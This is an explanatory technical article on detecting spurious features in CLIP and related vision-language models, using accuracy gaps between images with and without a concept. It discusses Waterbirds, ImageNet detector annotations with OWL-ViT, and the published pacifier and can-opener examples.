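# Finding spurious features in vision-language models from zero-shot accuracy gaps

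## Contrastive models, zero-shot classification and spurious features

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 for matching images with text, usually recognises a baby pacifier when there is a baby in the picture. When there is no baby, it often mistakes the pacifier for something else, such as a water bottle (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, 2023).

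A spurious feature of a class is something that often appears alongside the class but isn't part of it, such as a baby in photographs of pacifiers. A model that relies on the baby will still do well on many of these photographs, but it will fail on a pacifier in a drawer. One way to find spurious features is to sort the images of a class by what else they contain, usually with an automatic object detector, and compare the model's accuracy with and without each object. A person then looks at the largest differences and judges which are a problem.

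### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP, the best-known contrastive vision-language model, has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Training gives matching images and captions similar vectors, and mismatched ones dissimilar vectors. According to the survey *Generative Models* (2026), the only supervision is which text belongs to which image, with no separate labels for the objects in a picture.

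The pairs come from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, used 400 million of them. Training works through these in large batches. For each image, the model has to pick out the caption that came with it from among all the captions in the batch, 32,768 of them according to the company's announcement, OpenAI's *CLIP*. It also does the reverse, picking the right image for each caption. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with image vectors $u_i$ and caption vectors $v_i$, the quantity that training reduces is

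$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right].$$

All vectors have length one, so the product $u_i\cdot v_j$ is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$. If that probability is 1, its logarithm is zero and adds nothing to the loss. A model that assigned equal probability to 32,768 captions would have a loss of about 10.4. The second fraction is the same with images and captions swapped. The temperature $\tau$, which the model also learns, sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

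The loss formula uses only whole images and whole captions, without marking which part of an image a caption describes. The model can therefore lower the loss by using any image property that helps identify the right caption, even one that doesn't belong to what the caption names.

### Classifying without labelled examples

Zero-shot classification assigns an image to the class whose written description has the vector most similar to the image's, with no training on labelled examples of the task. For example, a model might compare a photograph of a baby with a pacifier to descriptions of three candidate classes: baby pacifier, water bottle and can opener.

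1. Write a prompt for each class, that is, a text that stands for it, such as "a photo of a can opener".
2. Run the three prompts through the text encoder. This gives three vectors, which serve for every image from then on.
3. Run the photograph through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image vector and each prompt vector, and choose the class with the highest.

With invented scores, the result might look like this:

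| Prompt | Cosine similarity | Share of the bet at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a baby pacifier | 0.27 | 88% |
| a photo of a water bottle | 0.25 | 12% |
| a photo of a can opener | 0.19 | under 0.1% |

CLIP predicts "baby pacifier". The last column is optional because converting similarities to shares doesn't change which class ranks first. Zero-shot accuracy is the fraction of images for which the top-ranked class is correct, regardless of the margin.

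People often write many prompts per class and average their vectors; the original CLIP paper used 80 templates. The list of candidate classes also matters, because CLIP always picks one of them. In a test by OpenAI, when the list contained race labels and a few terms like "criminal" and "animal", CLIP put about 32% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under into the offensive categories. Adding the class "child" cut this to about 9% with the same model and photographs.

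### What makes a feature spurious

A spurious feature is a concept that a model uses to recognise a class even though the concept is not part of what defines that class. A concept here is any nameable thing or property, other than the class itself, that an image may contain, such as a baby, water or a colour.

Every boat has some kind of hull, so a hull is a defining feature of a boat. Most photographed boats are also on water, but a boat on a trailer is still a boat. A classifier that predicts "boat" only when water is visible therefore relies on a spurious feature.

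A taxi's yellow colour is harder to classify than the water behind a boat. It is part of the object, and in some cities it is the quickest way to spot a cab, but plenty of taxis are black or white. Yang and colleagues treat the water as spurious and the yellow as a healthy attribute that a model may overemphasise. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) counts a feature as "core" only if it is always part of the object's definition, and as spurious otherwise, such as the fingers in pictures of a band aid. Taken literally, this rule makes the taxi's yellow spurious too. Anyone reviewing a list of suspected spurious features has to decide how to treat such cases.

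The definition also requires that the model *use* the concept. A concept can occur together with a class in the data without the model depending on it. CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, contains few blond men, and earlier studies had found that classifiers trained on it can do worse on them. Yang and colleagues expected the same of CLIP, but its accuracy was not worse on blond men, and they dropped the dataset from their experiments.

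### Why web captions can teach the wrong thing

Yang and colleagues explain the pacifier case by saying that babies and pacifiers often appear together in ImageNet, the labelled image collection on which they tested CLIP. This can't be quite right as stated, because the CLIP model learned from image-text pairs from the web, not from ImageNet's labels. But ImageNet's pictures also come from the web, so a pairing that is common in ImageNet is likely to be common in CLIP's training data too, and that probably explains the result. Outsiders cannot check this directly because OpenAI never published its 400 million training pairs.

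*SAGE* (2025) describes a plausible way for a model to learn to associate landbirds with woodland. A web photograph shows a landbird in front of trees, and its caption mentions only the bird. Training pulls the caption's vector towards the vector for the entire image, including the trees. After enough such pairs, the vector for the text "a photo of a landbird" may be close to those for pictures of woodland, even pictures without a bird.

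In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for a simplified model with linear encoders and images that have just two features, one tied to the object and one to the background. If object and background agree in nearly all training pairs, and the background takes up a large enough part of the image, the trained model makes many errors on test images where the two disagree. Real encoders are not linear, so the researchers also fine-tuned CLIP on nine kinds of object, each shown against its own colour in 80% of the training images, and then tested it with the colours changed. In one version the captions named only the object, and in the other they also named the background colour. Neither version was appreciably more robust than ordinary training on labels. The test is small and artificial, but it is evidence against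 the idea that fuller captions would be enough to fix the problem.

There is also evidence from real web captions. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, worked with LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs built to resemble OpenAI's private one. For pairs of words they computed the pointwise mutual information,

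$$\mathrm{pmi}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is high when $a$ and $b$ share captions more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object together with some other thing, and gave them to a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest values than for the 5% with the lowest. Larger models narrowed the difference only a little, from 14.8 points to 13.4.

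Qu and Xie also pasted small images of other objects into real ImageNet photographs and still found a 10-point difference between usual and unusual companion objects. This helps address the worry that generated pictures of odd combinations are simply worse pictures. Their method cannot detect anything that captions leave out, such as the trees behind the landbird.

Newer vision-language models, which answer questions in text, show the same weakness. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested one on images that kept an object's usual surroundings but not the object. The model wrongly reported the object in 56% to 65% of them. According to the paper, co-occurrence supplies a statistical signal, but whether this becomes a shortcut depends on what the model learns from it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*,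 tested 15 models on generated images that contained a misleading feature. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 50% of the questions about these images, compared with 85% of ordinary questions. The benchmark keeps only cases that at least one of three leading models had already gotten wrong, so these figures are a poor guide to how often such errors occur in everyday use.

### Right for the wrong reason

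A good score can mask a dependence of this kind. The standard comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an image classifier doing much the same. They compared a neural network with an older method, a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes. The two performed almost equally on horses, with average precision (a standard measure of detection quality) of 81.6 and 80.5. But about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright mark near the bottom edge, and the Fisher vector classifier had learned to rely on it.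 Removing the mark from a horse picture stopped the classifier from detecting a horse, and adding it to a picture of a sports car made it detect one. The same classifier recognised boats by the water beneath them and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", whereas the neural network relied on the wreck's outline.

The invented pacifier scores show how this would look in CLIP. Suppose 0.04 of the pacifier's 0.27 comes from the baby's face. Without the baby, the score drops to 0.23, below the water bottle's 0.25, and CLIP picks the wrong class. The image that includes the baby is still counted as correct, so the accuracy figure doesn't show that the answer depended on the face.

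### ImageNet, detectors and saliency maps

Researchers have usually studied such questions on ImageNet. According to OpenAI, more than 25,000 workers labelled its 14 million images with 22,000 categories. Most research uses a smaller version with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million labelled training images, or about 1,300 per class, plus a validation set with 50 per class. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known network trained on those labels, without using any of them. An ImageNet label gives only the picture's class, not other details such as whether there is a baby in the frame.

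An open-vocabulary detector can supply that information. It takes an image and a list of free-text queries, such as "baby", "hand" and "water", and returns boxes around the objects it finds, each with a probability for every query. A cut-off on the probability turns this into a yes or no for each concept in each image. The pacifier study used OWL-ViT, which Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues (2022) presented in *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers*. They started with a contrastive image-text model like CLIP, which normally pools its information about all parts of the image into one vector. They removed the pooling so that each part could propose its own box and vector, and then trained the model on about two million images with marked objects. Because OWL-ViT encodes queries separately from the image, it can handle thousands of them per image. Some newer models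 return exact outlines instead of boxes. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), for example, uses SAM3, which takes class names and returns masks of the matching regions.

A detector finds what is in the image, regardless of the classifier's output. A saliency map is a heat map of the image regions that most affected that output. Yang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which estimates from the network's internal gradients how strongly each region raised the score for a class. A newer method for CLIP, from *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), covers groups of related image patches and measures how much the prediction changes.

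A map for "baby pacifier" that highlights the baby's face is a reason for suspicion, but it is rarely decisive because the highlighted region can contain several things. Singla and Feizi show a map for a single neuron that covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it. They could tell which of the two the neuron responded to only by altering the image to increase the neuron's activity, which made the wires stronger.

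## The accuracy gap between images with and without a concept

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that CLIP is right on 80% of the pacifier images with a baby and on 30% of those without. The accuracy gap is then 50 percentage points. Yang and colleagues write it as

$$\delta(D,s)=\mathrm{acc}(D\mid s=1)-\mathrm{acc}(D\mid s=0),$$

where $D$ is a set of labelled images, $s=1$ picks out the images that contain the concept and $s=0$ those that don't. A positive gap means that the model does better when the concept is there, and a negative gap means that it does worse. The calculation takes only the model's answers, the labels and a yes or no for the concept in each image, so it works even for a classifier whose internals nobody can inspect.

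A good overall accuracy can hide a large gap. If a share $p$ of the images contain the concept, the overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two groups, and a little algebra gives

$$\mathrm{acc}(D)-\mathrm{acc}(D\mid s=0)=p\,\delta(D,s).$$

If 90% of the pictures in the invented example included a baby, CLIP would classify 75% of all pacifiers correctly. That overall accuracy doesn't show that it misses 70% of the pacifiers in pictures without a baby.

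### Comparing within one class

On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues computed the gap separately for each class, because models often fail in ways that are specific to a class. Pooling classes can also produce a gap for a concept that makes no difference within any class. Suppose a model recognises 90% of boats and 50% of screwdrivers, whether or not there is water in the picture. Most photographs of boats show water and hardly any photographs of screwdrivers do. If you pool the two classes, accuracy is close to 90% on images with water and much lower on the rest.

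Pooling can also hide a real gap. If water helps the model recognise one class and hurts it on another, the two effects partly cancel.

### Earlier failure analysis

The idea of sorting a model's errors by what is in the picture predates CLIP. Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research, one of the pacifier study's researchers, had worked on two earlier versions of the idea.

Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, examined a system that writes captions for photographs. Crowd workers saw 1,000 images with their captions and judged whether each caption was good enough to describe the image to a visually impaired person. They accepted 58% of the captions overall, but 80% for baseball scenes and 46% for a group of pictures of men with objects such as phones and ties. The researchers then trained decision trees (short chains of yes-or-no questions) to predict from the objects and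 activities in an image whether its caption would fail. Separate trees for each topic were right 76% of the time, compared with 60% for a single tree covering all topics. The most informative objects also differed between topics. Both results support computing accuracy gaps separately for each class.

Nushi and colleagues also found that a concept label can predict failure when the concept isn't in the image. The captioning system's detector reported a cat in 20% of the images, but only 3.8% contained one. "Cat" was among the most informative features because it indicated that the detector was confused.

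The second version no longer required people to list the concepts in advance. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) took its features from the neurons of a "robust" ResNet-50, a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. Neurons in such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise. For each class, the paper's method, Barlow, selects the 20 neurons whose activity is most informative about a model's errors, and a small decision tree finds the cut-off that best separates failures from successes. A person then looks at the images that activate the neuron most and names it, for example "greenery".

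A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 38.6% of ImageNet's monastery images, but 63.5% of those in which the greenery neuron was weakly active. Singla and colleagues report this as an increase of 24.8 points over the whole class, which is $p\,\delta$ in the formula above. Calculating the gap itself requires the share of images with weak greenery activation. These images accounted for 35.4% of the errors, so they made up $0.354\times 0.386/0.635$, or about 22%, of the class. The model's accuracy was therefore about 68% with greenery and 37% without, a gap of 32 points.

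Yang and colleagues also cite the same study on the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed of dog. They report that a robust ResNet-50 correctly classified 55% of the training images in this class, but only 24% of those in which the dog wore no collar. The accuracy gap between images with and without a collar must be larger than 31 points, because the 55% includes the dogs without collars.

These figures are not in Singla and colleagues' result tables, but they may come from the full results for all 1,000 classes, which the researchers planned to release. The ridgeback result in the tables covers images that a standard ResNet-50 *predicted* to be ridgebacks. The model was wrong on 20.9% of these images, and on 31.8% of those where the collar neuron activated only weakly.

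Grouping images by their true label shows which ridgebacks the model misses, while grouping them by prediction shows which other things it mistakes for ridgebacks. The published rates imply that the collar neuron was strong in about 74% of the correct predictions and 54% of the wrong ones. A model that ignored collars could produce this result if ridgebacks are photographed in collars more often than the dogs it confuses them with. The result in the tables is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the collar, and the 55% and 24% would be better evidence. The accuracy gap always groups images by true label, so it doesn't measure how a model responds to the concept in images that lack the class.

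### Zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds

Waterbirds, a benchmark from 2019, is unusually well suited to this comparison. Its creators cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of land or water. The two classes are landbirds and waterbirds, and about 95% of each class in the training images is on its usual background. Yang and colleagues first tested CLIP without any training on these images, so that imbalance cannot be the cause of the gaps they found. They used OpenAI's standard prompt templates and two released models with different image encoders, a ResNet-50 and the larger ViT-L/14, a transformer.

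| Image encoder | Class | Usual background | Other background | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Landbirds | 93.44% | 44.92% | 48.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 91.59% | 59.03% | 32.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | Landbirds | 99.29% | 90.20% | 9.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 55.61% | 33.96% | 21.7 |

With the ResNet-50, CLIP recognises nearly all landbirds on land but fewer than half of those on water. Its accuracy on waterbirds is a third lower on land than on water. These results are also a real example of how pooling classes can hide a concept's effect. If all four groups are the same size and the classes are pooled, accuracy is 68% on water and 76% on land, so water has a gap of just −8 points. Within the classes, the gap is −49 points for landbirds and +33 points for waterbirds.

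ViT-L/14 misclassifies 66% of waterbirds on land, but it also misclassifies 44% of them on water, where the background should help. The change of background therefore explains at most about 22 of the 66 percentage points of error on land.

Most of the rest looks like a general preference for the answer "landbird". There are only two possible answers, so every missed waterbird is one the model called a landbird. If the groups were equal in size, the ViT-L/14 would answer "landbird" 75% of the time and the ResNet-50 47% of the time. The class names may be partly responsible, since most people wouldn't call a duck or a gull a "waterbird" in a caption.

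That preference also makes the ViT's small gap for landbirds hard to interpret. A water background may lower the score for "landbird" considerably and still leave it above the score for "waterbird", in which case the prediction and the accuracy stay the same. The gap reflects a concept's effect only in images where the concept changes the prediction. The background could therefore affect the scores much more than the 9-point gap suggests.

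### Different figures for the same benchmark

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie et al., 2022) also tests a CLIP model from OpenAI on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on landbirds was 99.1% with land backgrounds and 90.5% with water backgrounds, within half a point of the ViT-L/14 figures above. Its accuracy on waterbirds was 88.3% with water backgrounds and 70.1% with land backgrounds, which is 33 and 36 points higher than the ViT-L/14 figures. The gap for waterbirds is still similar, at 18 points compared with 22.

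The prompts are an obvious possible explanation. Ranasinghe and colleagues represented each class by averaging the vectors for its species' names, such as "Mallard" and "Brown Pelican", instead of using the words "waterbird" and "landbird". If the ViT-L/14 does badly on waterbirds because of the word "waterbird", species names should help a lot on both backgrounds, which fits the figures. They also write that their results vary substantially with the choice of prompts.

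But they also added "background" as a third class, and they scored each location in the image separately instead of comparing one vector for the whole image with each prompt. They then left out the locations that looked like background. This procedure alone might well reduce the influence of the background.

The gap also depends on the model. Yang and colleagues used the same prompts for two models and found landbird gaps of 49 and 9 points. Ranasinghe and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 12 million image-text pairs, and it had gaps of 32 points for waterbirds and 33 for landbirds, much larger than those of the OpenAI model trained on 400 million. This evidence therefore doesn't show that either the image encoder or the prompts caused the difference between the two studies. Running one model with both sets of prompts and the usual zero-shot procedure would settle the question. Until then,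 a gap is best read as a property of a model together with its prompts, its list of classes and the test images.

### Worst-group accuracy, co-occurrence and causal effect

Papers on spurious features often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by combining class and concept. Worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap can rank models in opposite orders. The ViT-L/14 has a lower worst-group accuracy (34.0%, for waterbirds on land) than the ResNet-50 (44.9%, for landbirds on water), but its largest gap is 22 points, compared with 49 for the ResNet-50. Worst-group accuracy can be low because the model classifies one class poorly both with and without the concept.

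Average accuracy shows neither problem. Yang and colleagues weighted the four groups by their size in the training data, which gave averages of 90.8% for the ResNet-50 and 88.5% for the ViT-L/14. Landbirds on water make up less than 4% of that data, so a model can misclassify more than half of them while barely lowering its average.

The gap also doesn't measure how often the concept and the class occur together. That frequency is $p$ in the earlier formula, and $\delta$ can take any value whether $p$ is 10% or 99%. CLIP's results on CelebA already showed no loss of accuracy for blond men, a rare combination. Ranasinghe and colleagues provide a more direct comparison by training CLIPpy, a modified CLIP, on the same 12 million image-text pairs as the ordinary CLIP they trained. For each feature, CLIPpy keeps the strongest response from anywhere in the image, and its encoders start from weights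 pretrained on other data. Its gaps on Waterbirds were 2.0 points for waterbirds and 4.1 for landbirds, compared with 32.1 and 32.9 for the ordinary version, although the co-occurrences in the 12 million captions were the same. The scoring by location was designed with CLIPpy's strengths in mind, so the contrast may be smaller under the usual procedure.

The most tempting confusion is with a causal effect. For an image of a given class, let $Y_1$ be 1 if the model would be right with the concept in the picture and 0 if it would be wrong, and let $Y_0$ be the same for the picture without the concept. A real photograph gives only one of the two. Writing $E$ for an average over images, one can split the gap into two parts:

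$$\delta=E[Y_1-Y_0\mid s=1]+\big(E[Y_0\mid s=1]-E[Y_0\mid s=0]\big).$$

The first part of the gap is the concept's effect on accuracy for the images that contain it. The second is how much easier those images would be than the other images even with the concept removed. In the invented pacifier example, accuracy was 80% with a baby and 30% without. If someone edited the babies out of the first group and accuracy fell to 60%, the baby would account for 20 points of the gap, and a confounder, such as larger pacifiers in those pictures, would account for the other 30.

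On Waterbirds, the second part should be small because the dataset's creators chose the backgrounds. In ordinary photographs, whatever led someone to include the concept may also have changed the angle, distance or lighting. Singla and colleagues describe their analyses as correlational and name causal studies as the next step.

### From a gap to reliance

Yang and colleagues start from the observation that a model which has learned a spurious correlation usually does better on images with the spurious feature. That is an argument from reliance to a gap. Finding spurious features requires the opposite argument, from a gap to reliance, and this needs several more premises:

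1. Among images labelled as a class, the model is more accurate on those marked as containing a concept than on the others.
2. The marks are accurate enough that the two groups really do differ in the concept.
3. The difference is not a matter of chance, even allowing for the number of concepts that someone searched through to find it.
4. Nothing else that differs between the two groups explains the difference in accuracy.
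5. The labels are correct and the prompts describe the class fairly, so the gap isn't a product of wrong labels or an unlucky class name.
6. Therefore the concept itself makes the model more likely to choose the right class, which is to say that the model relies on it.
7. The concept is no part of what makes something a member of the class.
8. Therefore the concept is a spurious feature of the class for this model.

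How Waterbirds was built supports most of these premises. The people who built it know each bird's background because they added it themselves, and the test set has 5,794 images. The class names are the weak point. When the concept is a baby, a can or a hand in an ImageNet photograph, every premise after the first needs its own evidence.

The absence of an accuracy gap does not prove that a model ignores spurious features. Singla and Feizi point out that a model may classify all the images of a class correctly *because of* a spurious feature. A search based on failures, such as Barlow, then finds nothing because there are no errors to compare. Singla and Feizi therefore selected neurons by how much each contributes to predicting the class, whether or not the prediction is right.

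## From detector annotations to a ranked list: the study of CLIP on ImageNet

Unlike Waterbirds, ImageNet has no record of each picture's background, and Yang and colleagues didn't know in advance which concepts to check. They therefore ran a detector, OWL-ViT, to mark which objects from a long list of names each picture contains. For each class, they computed the accuracy gaps of a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They kept the five largest gaps per class, ranked these across all classes and looked through the top of the ranking for concepts that seemed spurious.

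### The list of object names

The names come from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 photographs that more than 33,000 crowd workers annotated. According to *Visual Genome* (2016), the paper that introduced the collection, workers wrote 50 short descriptions per photograph, each of one region. A worker then listed the objects in each description and drew a box around each object. In "woman in shorts is standing behind the man", the objects are the woman, the shorts and the man.

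When people caption a whole photograph, they mostly describe its main subject. In the paper's example, a picture from an older dataset has three captions, all about the elephant in it. By the fortieth description of a picture, people have to describe the background and smaller things, where many spurious features are found.

Workers may use different words for the same thing, such as "bike" and "bicycle", so Visual Genome maps names to synsets, which are sets of synonyms in the lexical database WordNet. Yang and colleagues used the synsets of the object names as their list, but don't report how many there were. Visual Genome's creators give the number of object categories as 76,340 in one place and over 17,000 in another, perhaps because only the larger figure counts synonyms separately.

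Yang and colleagues then removed all names that are also ImageNet classes. They give no reason, but an obvious one is that the largest gap for a class might otherwise come from the class object itself. If "pacifier" were on the list, for example, the detector would mark the pictures in which the pacifier is large and clear, and CLIP would probably do better on those.

But the removal can hide spurious features. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include bibs, diapers, cribs and cradles, so none of these could be listed as a possible spurious feature for the pacifier class, however much CLIP relied on them.

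### How OWL-ViT matches names to boxes

OWL-ViT divides a picture into a grid of square patches and produces one box and one vector for each. A square picture 768 pixels wide, with patches 32 pixels wide, has 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each box starts out centred on its patch, and the model predicts how far its position and size should differ from that default, so the box can extend beyond the patch.

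The text encoder turns each query, such as "baby", into a vector as well. The model compares every box with every query and converts each similarity into a score between 0 and 1. If $p_{jq}$ is the score of box $j$ for query $q$, the usual way to decide whether the picture contains the concept is

$$s_q=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \max_j p_{jq}\ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $t$ is the confidence threshold. One box above the threshold is enough, and its location makes no difference to the gap.

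The model scores each query independently, whereas zero-shot classification picks one class from a list. A box can therefore score highly for both "baby" and "person", or low for every query. Minderer and colleagues trained the model this way because objects in their training data can have several correct labels, such as "toy" and "elephant" for a toy elephant. For each training picture, they also supplied at least 50 names of things that were absent or assumed to be absent, so that the model would learn to give these low scores.

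The detector should recognize many of the objects named on the list, because its training data included Visual Genome's object labels. But the versions of OWL-ViT differ considerably in accuracy. On LVIS, a test set with 1,203 categories, the versions built on CLIP had average precisions from 22.1 to 34.6. The range was 18.9 to 31.2 on the rare categories, for which the researchers had removed all boxes from the training data. A list taken from 50 descriptions per picture is likely to include many rare things, so the choice of version could affect which suspects appear.

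Using a detector built on CLIP to examine CLIP is also risky, because both start from the same kind of image-text training and may share some errors.

### What the threshold decides

In Hugging Face's *OWL-ViT* documentation, the default threshold is 0.1. Its worked example uses the queries "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the model finds two cats, with scores of 0.71 and 0.72, and no dog. Any threshold from 0.1 to 0.7 would give the same result.

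Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, measured scores for eight kinds of object in everyday photographs, with 80 pictures of each. OWL-ViT's mean score was 0.085 for small objects (under 32 × 32 pixels in area) and 0.279 for large ones (at least 96 × 96). A small object with the mean score would count as absent at a threshold of 0.1, and even a large one would at 0.3. A picture marked as having no baby may therefore contain a small one in the background.

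The detector's output also depends on the wording of the query. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *LexiDet-OVD*, show a photograph of someone at a food truck, for which OWL-ViT draws the same box whether the query is "human" or "person". The box scores 0.087 for "human" and 0.199 for "person", so a threshold of 0.1 would keep only the "person" detection. They also tested sets of equivalent wordings for 30 classes on 800 pictures. OWL-ViT's average precision was 19.8 points higher with the best wording for each class than with the worst. For its successor, OWLv2, the difference was 5.4 points.

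A synset can contain several words, and someone has to choose which to give the detector. Combining several phrasings can reduce this problem. Minderer and colleagues combined seven prompt templates, and without this step one version of their model lost 2.8 points of average precision on LVIS overall and 5.5 points on the rare categories.

General names tend to score lower than specific ones. Soon and Hsieh tested this on large objects with a different detector, Grounding DINO. With the same pictures and boxes, the mean score fell from 0.40 for a specific query such as "a dog" to 0.19 for "an object". If OWL-ViT behaves similarly, a single threshold for the whole list will miss "animal" more often than "dog".

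Yang and colleagues don't report which version of OWL-ViT they used, what threshold they set or how they worded the queries. Anyone who wants to repeat the search would have to look for these settings in the code released with the paper. The settings could change which pictures count as containing a concept, and therefore the size of the accuracy gap and the ranking of suspected spurious features.

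More recent work has chosen thresholds systematically. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) describes a sweep on LVIS from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, in which 0.2 gave the best results for OWLv2. The sweep was for earlier detectors that have no separate output for whether a concept is present. Such an output would work well for finding spurious features, since the accuracy gap depends only on whether the concept is present.

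### Why the search used training images

ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class but only 50 validation images. If a concept appears in 10% of a class's images, the validation set has about five images with the concept, and a single mistake changes the accuracy on them by 20 percentage points. With the roughly 130 such images in the training set, the change is less than one point. Yang and colleagues therefore searched the training images and kept the validation images for testing their fine-tuning method.

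Using ImageNet's training images to measure accuracy would be a poor choice for an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which has learned their labels and so makes fewer, and perhaps different, errors on them than on new images. CLIP didn't learn from these labels, so its predictions on the training images are still zero-shot, and the set serves as a larger test set. Some of the images may have been in CLIP's web data with their captions, but that could equally be true of the validation images.

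### From gaps to a ranking

With 1,000 classes and up to five concepts for each, the pooled list could have up to 5,000 entries. The limit of five prevents a single class from filling the top of the ranking, but it can also exclude possible spurious features, because many concepts appear together. Most pictures of a baby with a pacifier also show a face, a mouth and a head, and the accuracy gaps for these concepts may be about as large as the gap for "baby". If these related concepts took up all five places, an unrelated spurious feature for the same class would be dropped.

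The list ranks concepts from the highest gap to the lowest, so the search targets concepts whose presence goes with better accuracy. A concept that distracts the model has a negative gap and ends up at the bottom, so one would have to read the list from that end as well to find distractions.

The ranking also ignores how many images lack the concept. Let $p$ again be the share of images that contain it. If the model did as well on the other images as it does on these, its accuracy on the class would rise by

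$$\mathrm{acc}(D\mid s=1)-\mathrm{acc}(D)=(1-p)\,\delta(D,s).$$

A gap of 60 points for a concept missing from 2% of the images would then account for only 1.2 points of accuracy, while a gap of 20 points for a concept missing from half of them would account for 10. Ranking by $\delta$ puts the first concept on top, which makes sense if the concern is unusual images. Ranking by $(1-p)\,\delta$ is better for reducing the total number of errors.

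### The five published suspects

Yang and colleagues published five of the concepts they judged spurious, each with the class that CLIP confused with the correct one.

| Class | Concept | Accuracy gap in points | Confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | Baby | 62.1 | Water bottle |
| Can opener | Can | 45.2 | Letter opener |
| Eraser | Hand | 18.5 | Pencil case |
| Whistle | Ring | 15.2 | Padlock |
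| Pencil sharpener | Pencil | 8.37 | Pencil case |

These five examples are probably not the five largest gaps in the ranking, since it would be surprising if a gap of 8 points came fifth among up to 5,000 entries. The researchers chose them after inspecting the top concepts, but they don't report how many concepts they inspected or rejected. The table is therefore evidence that the search can find plausible spurious features, but we can't estimate from it what share of the large gaps come from such features.

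Most of the concepts relate to how people use the object. Someone photographing a can opener may well show it on a can, and a pencil sharpener is often pictured with a pencil in it. Yang and colleagues observe that such concepts are closely related to the class but not necessarily part of its definition. Their Grad-CAM saliency maps often highlight the can instead of the opener.

The ring is harder to interpret because it could be a piece of jewellery or the metal loop that attaches a whistle to a cord. WordNet keeps different meanings of "ring" in separate synsets, but the distinction is lost if the detector receives only the word. If OWL-ViT was marking the loops, the case for calling the concept spurious is weaker, because the loop is arguably part of many whistles.

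Yang and colleagues give three different figures for the pacifier. Their table lists a gap of 62.1 points, their description of the ImageNet data gives a drop of 69.1 points when there is no baby, and their fine-tuning results start from a gap of 69.2 points on the validation set. Most likely, 62.1 is the figure for the training images and the other two are the same validation result with a rounding error. But this is a guess, because they give the 69.1 figure in a passage where they also explain that the search ran on training images. They also call the concept "baby" in some places and "baby face" in others. If they used both as queries, the two groups of images would have differed, and so would the gaps.

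On the validation set, CLIP's accuracy on pacifiers without a baby is 30.8%. Adding the gap of 69.2 points gives 100%, so CLIP must have recognised every pacifier pictured with a baby. This result is striking, but the class has only 50 validation images, so 30.8% must be 4 out of 13, 8 out of 26 or 12 out of 39.

The gap for the can opener seems to have been smaller on the validation images. Before fine-tuning, CLIP's worst-group accuracy there was 75%, so its accuracy with and without a can differed by at most 25 points, compared with 45.2 points in the table. But the two figures may not be comparable. In this part of the study, the researchers fine-tuned the model only on can openers and letter openers, and they don't specify whether CLIP also chose between just these two classes before fine-tuning, which would be easier than choosing among 1,000. The same uncertainty applies to the pacifier's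 69.2.

### No drop on CelebA

On CelebA, the task was to classify hair colour, and the suspected spurious feature, gender, was known beforehand. Earlier classifiers trained on these portraits could do worse on blond men, but CLIP did not. Yang and colleagues concluded that CLIP had not learned the correlation between gender and hair colour, and that contrastive models may have different spurious features from classifiers trained on labels.

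One likely reason is that the earlier classifiers learned the link from CelebA itself. Zero-shot CLIP wasn't trained on CelebA's labels, so the dataset's shortage of blond men could not affect it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP wasn't trained on Waterbirds labels either and still had gaps of up to 49 points there. Presumably its web data linked birds to their surroundings more strongly than it linked hair colour to gender.

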